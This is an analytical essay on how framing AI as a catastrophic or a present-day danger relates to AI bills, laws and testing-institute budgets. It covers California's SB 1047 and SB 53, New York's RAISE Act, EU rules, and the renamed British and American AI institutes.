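By their figures, ControlAI gained support from MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on European Union membership. The People's Pledge persuaded 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months, with the rest of its supporters in the Lords and the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, so ControlAI may still have achieved more with fewer advantages. But the campaigns differed in subject, staff, decade and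 request, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of framing.

Researchers can run randomized experiments in legislatures. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about pending proposals. A campaign could test AI framings in a similar way by randomly giving each parliamentarian who accepts a meeting a briefing on either extinction or present harms, while keeping the briefer and the request for binding regulation the same.

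Such a trial would need more meetings than ControlAI has held. If 140 briefings were split equally between two groups and about half of the participants signed, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the gap were at least about 24 percentage points. Detecting a ten-point gap would take nearly 800 briefings, more than the number of MPs in the House of Commons. Supporters who talked to colleagues in the other group would make a difference even harder to detect. No trial of this kind on AI appears to have been published.

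### From signatures to a government's agenda

Signing a request is easier for a parliamentarian than voting against the government, and ControlAI's request has become more demanding. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. That is fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had endorsed binding regulation by May, although the two lists don't cover exactly the same people. The government replied that the bill, which ControlAI had drafted, was not the right approach. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law.

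The campaign has been more successful at getting parliament to discuss the subject. It has contributed to two debates in the House of Lords. In November, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that one of the campaign's supporters would lead the first such debate in the Commons.

From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. This difference suggests why a framing could win over backbenchers without changing the government's position, though meetings don't prove influence.

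Other framings were reaching parliament at the same time. Within days of the letter about superintelligence, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of oversight (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). Legislators also sometimes discuss different dangers together. At an American congressional roundtable in April 2026, members raised leaks of government data, fake pornography and fears of destruction (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). If such a group later backs a law, its members may have been responding to different warnings.

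## What bills and laws show about framing and the choice of measures

Bills and laws show which measures legislators attach to which dangers, because drafters must write down who has to do what. A parliamentarian who only endorses a warning about extinction doesn't have to choose between evaluations, liability and compute reporting. Bills and laws are much weaker evidence that a different description of the danger would have led to different measures.

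### How to read a legislative record

Researchers can compare bills by coding them, which means sorting each text into fixed categories. Useful categories here are the harm the bill names, its supporters' main argument, the measures it contains, and what happened to it.

The harm is hard to code because a single bill comes with several documents. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. Its analysis opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "human extinction". It later quoted a statement by the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, who began with AI's benefits for medicine, climate science and wildfire forecasting and did not mention a catastrophe. A coder could record a catastrophe frame or an opportunity frame, depending on which passage they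 used.

One solution is to code each document separately and identify the harm it addresses from the definitions that trigger legal duties. Drafters can add an optimistic preamble to any bill without affecting what companies must do, so the definitions are better evidence of the bill's focus. Under this rule, SB 1047 counts as a bill about catastrophic harm, since its duties concerned mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million.

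Two people should independently classify the same bills by frame, then check how far their agreement exceeds chance. Suppose they sort 100 bills into three frames and agree on 80. If each person used the three frames equally often, they would agree on about a third of the bills by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, would then be (0.80 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

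Coders also need failed bills and earlier drafts, because a study of enacted laws alone would miss every measure that a governor vetoed or that legislators removed to win votes.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, gives a summary and status for each document. Its entry for the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, for example, lists risk assessments, annual audits and incident reports, and marks the bill as defunct. A researcher could collect measures and outcomes from such entries, but would have to add the supporters' arguments from hearings, letters and press releases. No published study appears to have done this for a large set of AI bills and then compared the outcomes of bills framed in different ways.

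### California's two bills

Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. The state senate approved an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, and the legislature passed both bills. If framing explains why only SB 53 became law, it must have mainly influenced the governor.

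Both texts are about catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) concerned "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a hugely destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. SB 53 is more explicit about machines escaping control, since its findings mention "loss of control" and those of SB 1047 did not.

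The measures changed far more than the stated danger.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies covered | All developers of such models | Main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them | Publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of the results |
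| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Computing clusters | Operators identify large customers and ask whether they plan to train a covered model | No duties |
| Money the state can claim | Damages, plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute (30% for later violations) | Up to $1 million per violation |

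SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis of the bill that developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, which gives the company a reason to promise little. Publishing the plans may encourage companies to promise more, since journalists and rivals can compare them.

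The audits matter most for funding. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to hire an outside auditor each year, which would have given audit firms a steady income without any public grant. SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, and a company may answer that it uses none.

Liability almost disappeared after SB 1047, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued them for compensation and punitive damages. A court would have considered how well the developer had investigated the risks and how its safety plan compared with those of similar developers, so good testing would have been a partial defence. The bill would also have voided any contract clause that passed this liability on to a developer's customers.

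Under SB 53 the attorney general can only seek a fine for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken plan. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under SB 1047 the maximum penalty would have been $100 million, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. People injured by an AI system can still sue under California's ordinary law, which neither bill restricted.

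Neither bill contained full compute reporting, but SB 1047 came closer. It would have required operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to keep records on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to give those records to the attorney general on request. A cluster running at that speed would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at full capacity. SB 53 uses computing power only to decide which developers the law covers.

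### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the first bill but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that a model's cost and computing power are poor signs of danger, that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

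A year later, Newsom gave balance, California's leadership and national security as reasons for signing SB 53 (*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, 2025). Neither his message nor the press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), mentions catastrophe, although the law defines the term at length.

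Newsom used the opportunity frame both in the veto and at the signing of SB 53, so these messages don't show that a catastrophe frame failed and an opportunity frame succeeded. In the veto, he cited California's 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies as a reason for caution about regulation. His office repeated the figure when he signed SB 53, this time as a reason to regulate.

His objection to judging models by size also applies to SB 53. The law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a test of company revenue, so it leaves out small firms with dangerous models. Before the final vote, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators that the revenue test would leave "very real risks" from smaller developers unaddressed. These opponents of the bill were using the catastrophe frame too.

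Newsom signed anyway, perhaps because the objection had never been decisive. Or he may have been willing to accept a crude threshold for light duties but not for heavy ones. That would be reasonable, since a company covered by mistake loses much less if it only has to publish a document.

### Why the pair cannot isolate framing

Too much else changed between SB 1047 and SB 53 to isolate the effect of framing. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The bill also worried prominent politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Trade groups still objected to SB 53, but it contained less that they opposed. Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that it would formalise what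 the company and many rivals already did, unlike the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

The sponsors also changed. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53. Economic Security California Action, a group concerned with economic power, co-sponsored both. Its announcement, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), praised the law for its safety rules and for widening access to computing power through CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The law sets up a group to design CalCompute, but only once a budget provides the money. More than 50 organisations supported SB 53, including unions, children's charities, privacy campaigners and groups worried about extinction, so legislators could have heard arguments for it in several frames.

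Newsom had also received the evidence he asked for. Experts he appointed after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They recommended openness about risks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, under the motto "trust but verify". They compared AI companies with tobacco firms, which had known for years that smoking caused cancer and hidden it. Disclosure naturally addresses concealment, so this comparison may have influenced the choice of measures more than any warning about extinction did.

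The experts may also be part of the reason liability disappeared. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025) criticised them for not considering liability substantively, and likened the creation of the group to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Legislators then followed the experts' report selectively. It emphasised independent evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on company size, but the final law requires no such evaluation and has a revenue threshold.

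Changes to a single bill are better evidence than a comparison of the two bills, because the sponsor, the state and the stated danger stay the same. SB 53 was about catastrophe throughout, but shortly before it passed, legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee wrote that the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns".

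SB 1047 had changed in a similar way. The June 2024 version would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, which sounds closer to a guarantee than the "reasonable care" in the final text. It would also have created a state Frontier Model Division, funded by fees from developers. Legislators removed both the division and this way of funding public oversight before they passed the bill.

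These amendments show that a bill's measures can become much weaker while the framing stays the same. The framing may still have mattered, because Wiener might not have had a bill at all without the warnings of catastrophe.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) followed a similar course. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that the act addresses catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, while most US state laws on AI address bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

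Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with that of California's SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators accepted the Californian law as a base but negotiated some stricter provisions back in. For example, companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules.

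Law firms describe the reduced fines differently. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones under the December 2025 deal, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a cap of $1 million per violation after the final amendments. In both accounts, the maximum fine for a first violation fell by 90%.

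Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as she wrote in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave her another reason to stay close to an existing law. She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

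New York's law adds little to California's as evidence that a catastrophe frame leads to disclosure rules, because New York's governor copied much of California's text. The second law is closer to an imitation than to an independent decision. A researcher who coded 20 states with the same borrowed wording would have little more evidence than two or three of those states would provide.

### Compute reporting in Washington and Brussels

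The clearest American example of compute reporting was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, security and safety test results. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

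The order mixed frames, with sections on workers, civil rights, innovation and national security. Its reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden's lawyers therefore had to connect reporting with national defence, whatever his reasons for wanting it. When a law limits the purposes officials may pursue, the harm stated in a policy may reflect the available legal power more than anyone's campaigning.

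President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The complaint about innovation fits an opportunity frame, but Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, on subjects from climate to immigration. The change of president is enough to explain this, so the revocation does not show whether a rule described in more hopeful terms would have survived.

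The European Union wrote its compute rule into a statute, which is harder to undo. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also consider other signs of influence. Bommasani and colleagues list several, including the size of the training data, results on capability tests and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

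The AI Act's stated purpose is to improve the European market and encourage the use of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Its preamble lists weapons and loss of control among the systemic risks, but they are not its main subject. Compute reporting thus became law in Europe as part of a much wider package. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rule, and legislators added it during negotiations that overlapped with the release of ChatGPT. New warnings about AI arrived at the same time as ChatGPT, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the rule.

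### Liability and present harms

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. For example, a rejected job applicant might sue a company that screened her with faulty software. She may be able to show that the company broke a rule about checking its data, but not how the breach affected the decision, because she can't inspect the software. Under the directive, if she proved the breach and the damage, and a link between the breach and the decision was reasonably likely, the court would have presumed the link unless the company disproved it. Courts could also have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems.

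The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement between the EU's institutions, and later did so. On the day of the announcement, Vance warned the Paris summit against excessive regulation, and many commentators connected the two. The Commission must have drafted its plans before he spoke, though it had certainly heard the same argument from others. The withdrawal left another route to compensation, the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

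California took the opposite approach in SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53, following reports of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if users might otherwise think it is a person, have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and remind users they know to be children to take breaks. Anyone injured because a company breaks the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

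SB 243 gives individuals a right to sue that SB 53 doesn't, even though Governor Newsom signed both within two weeks. The simplest explanation is that a grieving family can go to court, whereas SB 53 deals mainly with disasters that haven't happened. But a sympathetic victim wasn't enough to make Newsom accept every measure. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, because he feared it would amount to a complete ban on minors using them.

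The same counting problem arises with Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. This doesn't show that bills on present harms succeed more often, because he did not say how many such bills he had vetoed or how demanding the signed ones were.

### A ban and a delay in the same amendment

An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nude images, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and came from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, some by 16 months to December 2027 and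 others by 12 months to August 2028.

"High-risk" here refers mainly to present harms. The category includes software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and AI used as a safety component in machinery. Companies that make such systems will have to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. The amendment that immediately banned one present harm therefore also delayed protection against many others.

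A trade would mean that some legislators accepted the delay only to get the ban, or the ban only to get the delay. The order of events makes the simplest version of such a trade less likely. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its main stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and its proposal contained no ban on nudification. Legislators added the ban during the negotiations, after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had spread large numbers of sexualised images of women and children online.

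The ban could still have made the delay easier to vote for, since members of parliament could tell voters that the same law protected children. The law's passage shows only that a majority accepted the two measures together, so confirming this would take records of the negotiations or interviews with members who would otherwise have voted no.

If there was a trade, it doesn't fit the distraction hypothesis, because nobody gave up protection against present harms to gain protection against extinction. Legislators would have exchanged slow, technical duties for a ban on a practice whose victims everybody could picture. Bias evaluations could be traded away in the same way, since applicants often never learn that a program rejected them unfairly.

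### Warnings without a law

Official warnings of catastrophe don't always lead to legislation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how British politicians have talked about AI. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, and thought existing regulation was sufficient. The following year Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". His question did not immediately change policy either.

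After ChatGPT's release, British ministers shifted their focus from present harms to catastrophic risk and set up a public testing body, but they passed no law on the development of the most advanced models. A new government promised one in 2024 but had not delivered it when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Britain had therefore adopted no binding rules for frontier developers under either framing. Even as their language about AI changed, ministers continued to want economic growth and, after leaving the EU, freedom to differ from its rules.

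The strongest AI measure in the US Congress is paired with the strongest catastrophe framing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

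Amodei's proposals of 30 November are also based on warnings about loss of control, but they would make testing compulsory and let the government block particular training runs. So by early December 2026, people who described much the same danger were asking Congress for a permanent ban, a temporary pause or a system of tests. Accepting the warning does little to help a legislator choose among them. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but to make any of these measures law they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

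### Which frames accompany which measures

The table codes each case by the harm that triggers its main duties.

| Case | Main stated harm | Measures closest to evaluations, liability or compute reporting | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Tests, audits, damages, customer records at computing clusters | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Published test plans and results, incident reports | Signed, September 2025 |
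| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Published safety plans, incident reports | Signed, December 2025; in force January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110, reporting rule | National security | Compute reporting, test results | Revoked, January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Mixed | Compute notification, evaluations | In force |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Present harm | Easier proof in claims for damages | Withdrawn, 2025 |
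| California SB 243 | Present harm | Right to sue | Signed, October 2025 |
| EU nudification ban | Present harm | None (a prohibition) | Applies from December 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Catastrophe | None as its main aim (a ban and a pause) | Introduced, September 2026 |

Duties based on computing power appear only in texts about the most powerful models, and rules that help individuals sue appear only in texts about present harms. These pairings are expected given how the measures work, so drafters might choose them even if framing had no effect on anyone's opinion.

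Bills with one framing were not clearly more likely to become law than bills with another. In the table, two catastrophe bills became law in weakened form and one failed, while two present-harm proposals became law and one was withdrawn. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they don't show how often AI bills in general become law.

Even a complete set of bills could be misleading about the effect of framing. Suppose researchers code 100 hypothetical bills, and governors and legislators care only about how heavy the duties are, so they pass 40% of light bills and 10% of heavy ones regardless of how the bills are framed.

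| Frame | Light bills passed | Heavy bills passed | All bills passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 4 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Present harm | 16 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The present-harm frame makes no difference to how anyone votes, but it seems to double a bill's chances only because more of the catastrophe bills contain heavy duties. Comparing bills with similarly heavy duties would remove this apparent advantage. But if talk of catastrophe leads drafters to write heavy duties, that comparison would also hide a real effect of the frame.

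A bill reintroduced with the same text and a new argument would be better evidence of framing's effect, especially if the same legislators voted both times. SB 1047 and SB 53 are nearly the opposite, because the stated danger stayed much the same while the duties changed.

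## Government testing bodies and budgets as official language changed

Governments can fund evaluations without passing any law about AI. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a public testing body with "safety" in its name, and each removed that word in the first half of 2025. Readers can compare the published budgets from before and after the name changes, but the comparison is rough because the governments chose the new names for their own reasons and much else changed at the same time.

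### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The language of international AI summits had already begun to change. At the first summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned in a joint declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments made safety one of three aims, calling for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI".

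France named its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the closing statement was about AI "for people and the planet". Neither Britain nor the United States signed it. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reports that the British government thought the statement lacked "practical clarity". India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and gave it a motto that began "welfare for all".

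None of these texts committed governments to spend a particular sum, but ministers announced money alongside them. At Seoul, Britain offered £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI's risks. At Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, roughly 10,000 times as much, most of it private and much of it for data centres. The investors wanted data centres anyway and would probably have built them whatever the summit was called, though the investment fits its theme of action.

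### Britain's institute

When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, the government said the institute would examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but would gain a team on criminal misuse and work more closely with defence scientists. Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change".

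Both statements could be true if the institute had done little work on bias. The first test results it published, in May 2024, covered five language models. Staff tested the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their skill at cyberattacks, their ability to act on their own and how easily users could get around their safeguards. None of the tests measured bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that its focus had been on security from the start, and the 2024 results mostly support his claim.

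Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. His main example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that had offered companies up to £400,000, less than the institute was spending every three days.

Computing overstated the change when it reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. Kyle told the committee that Britain must not ignore dangers from "the models themselves", and in December 2025 a minister confirmed that loss of control was still part of the institute's work (Narayan, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw the renaming as a turn towards defence and national security. The new partnerships support that reading more than the idea that Britain had stopped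 worrying about catastrophe.

| | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Stated remit | All risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control, but not bias |
| Public money | £100 million to start, through the taskforce it grew out of | £240 million in June 2025 and £120 million more in October 2026 |
| Technical staff | Over 30 (May 2024) | Over 100 (2025–26) |
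| Models tested since its founding | Results published for 5 (May 2024) | More than 30 (2025–26) |

The later figures for staff and models come from the annual report of DSIT (2026), the institute's parent department. The institute has also kept testing the newest systems. A minister told the House of Lords that it had examined Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

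The budget did not clearly rise or fall after the renaming. In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the June 2025 settlement gave the institute £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Barker (2025), in *Spending Review*, says the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. The institute's share comes to £60 million a year if it covers the same four years, which is slightly less than before even without accounting for inflation, or £80 million a year if it covers only three.

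A clear increase in funding came 20 months after the name change. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the same four years, the two sums would give the institute £90 million a year.

### America's institute

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The body's original tasks included developing standards for testing models, finding ways to authenticate AI-generated content and working on AI's "known impacts". In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation,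 and said the centre would study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Its tests had already concentrated on some of these dangers. In late 2024 it examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with the British institute, looking mainly at biology, cyberattacks and software development. The bigger change was in whose models it tested and why. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing the performance and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models. It also measured how often the DeepSeek models repeated Chinese government narratives, so it was still testing for bias, though of a different kind.

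By March 2026, the first two of CAISI's five focus areas were adoption in the American economy and adoption abroad (NIST, 2026). The other three were competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

Despite all this, Congress kept CAISI's funding almost the same. For the 2024 fiscal year, under President Biden, it provided up to $10 million to set up the institute, which was later renamed CAISI. For 2026, under President Trump, it again provided "up to" $10 million, as Federal Budget IQ reports. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) gives CAISI's funding as $55 million, but that is the minimum for all of NIST's work on AI.

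Trump then asked for $16 million on top of the existing base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the total at $28 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values". With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year by 2029 instead of five.

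The name of a government testing body is a poor guide to what it does. Britain and America had both dropped the word "safety" from the names of theirs, but Britain's government had announced that its institute would not focus on freedom of speech, while America's government asked for money to focus on it.

The table shows how unusual the proposed increase was within NIST. It leaves out local projects that members of Congress add to the agency's budget.

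| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI work, including CAISI | $51 million | $56 million | $73 million |
| Staff positions in AI | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| NIST as a whole | $1,157 million | $1,184 million | $854 million |

Trump's budget request would increase NIST's AI funding by 30% while cutting the agency's overall budget by 28%. AI was the only NIST programme for which he requested an increase. NIST used much the same language of American leadership to describe its work on quantum technology and biotechnology but proposed cutting those programmes by 32% and 35%, so the descriptions alone did not show which of the three would gain.

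Congress doesn't have to follow the president's request, though. For fiscal year 2026, Trump asked for $832 million for NIST, which would have cut funding for its laboratories by 17% (NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025), but Congress provided more than twice that total. By June 2026, the House had marked up a 2027 budget that would give NIST more than Trump requested overall but slightly less for its laboratory programmes, which include AI.

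### Safety, adoption and computing in the same budgets

Britain's action plan allows the fairest comparison, because the money comes from one settlement for one period. The institute's £240 million was 12% of the £2 billion. Up to £500 million, or 25%, was for a new Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies. Much of the rest was for public computing power, training and the use of AI in public services. The official figures are hard to reconcile, because the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report gives £2 billion for computing alone. If that excluded the money for the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, the institute's share of the three sums would be about 9%.

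Healey's October 2026 package divided new money very differently. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £621 million in itemised spending, two-thirds of it for security. (The total was over £700 million, according to Koopman, 2026, in *Budget 2026*.) The Treasury listed these security programmes:

| Programme | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
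| AI biosecurity | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, plus surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| Cyber defence | £130 million | AI tools that find weaknesses and protect important systems |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models, research and technical standards |

Only the last of these pays mainly for evaluations. The cyber programmes buy AI tools to defend against attacks, so they could be counted as either safety spending or AI adoption. Saying that Britain had spent £415 million on AI safety would be defensible, but it would overstate the money for testing models more than threefold. None of the three programmes pays for enforcing liability or compute reporting, or for testing models for bias.

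Fears about jobs, a present harm, did attract some money. The Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, and presented this as a response to workers' concerns. Warnings about jobs ranked first in Trippenbach and colleagues' comparison of messages, but here they led to research funding rather than to any of the three safety measures.

The Treasury defended the security programmes by arguing that Britain would gain AI's economic benefits only if its infrastructure could withstand attacks. Kyle had made the same argument in 2025. A government can therefore describe AI mainly as an opportunity and present testing as a way to secure that opportunity.

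An equivalent ratio is hard to calculate for the United States because its spending on AI adoption and computing is scattered across many departments, but the two institutes are easier to compare. The British institute's £60 million a year is about $80 million at October 2026 exchange rates, eight times what Congress allowed CAISI for 2026 and three times what Trump requested for 2027.

Trump's 2027 budget also shows that an increase for one testing body may be a poor guide to safety spending in general. It proposed cutting $707 million from CISA, the agency that helps defend American infrastructure against cyberattacks. MeriTalk quotes the White House budget office complaining that CISA had been "more focused on censorship" than on protecting critical systems. In this case hostile language did accompany a proposed cut, which was 44 times as large as the increase for CAISI. Congress could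 still change both, as GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) points out.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Official American language changed again on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump issued an executive order the same day, and Vice-President Vance praised the government's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

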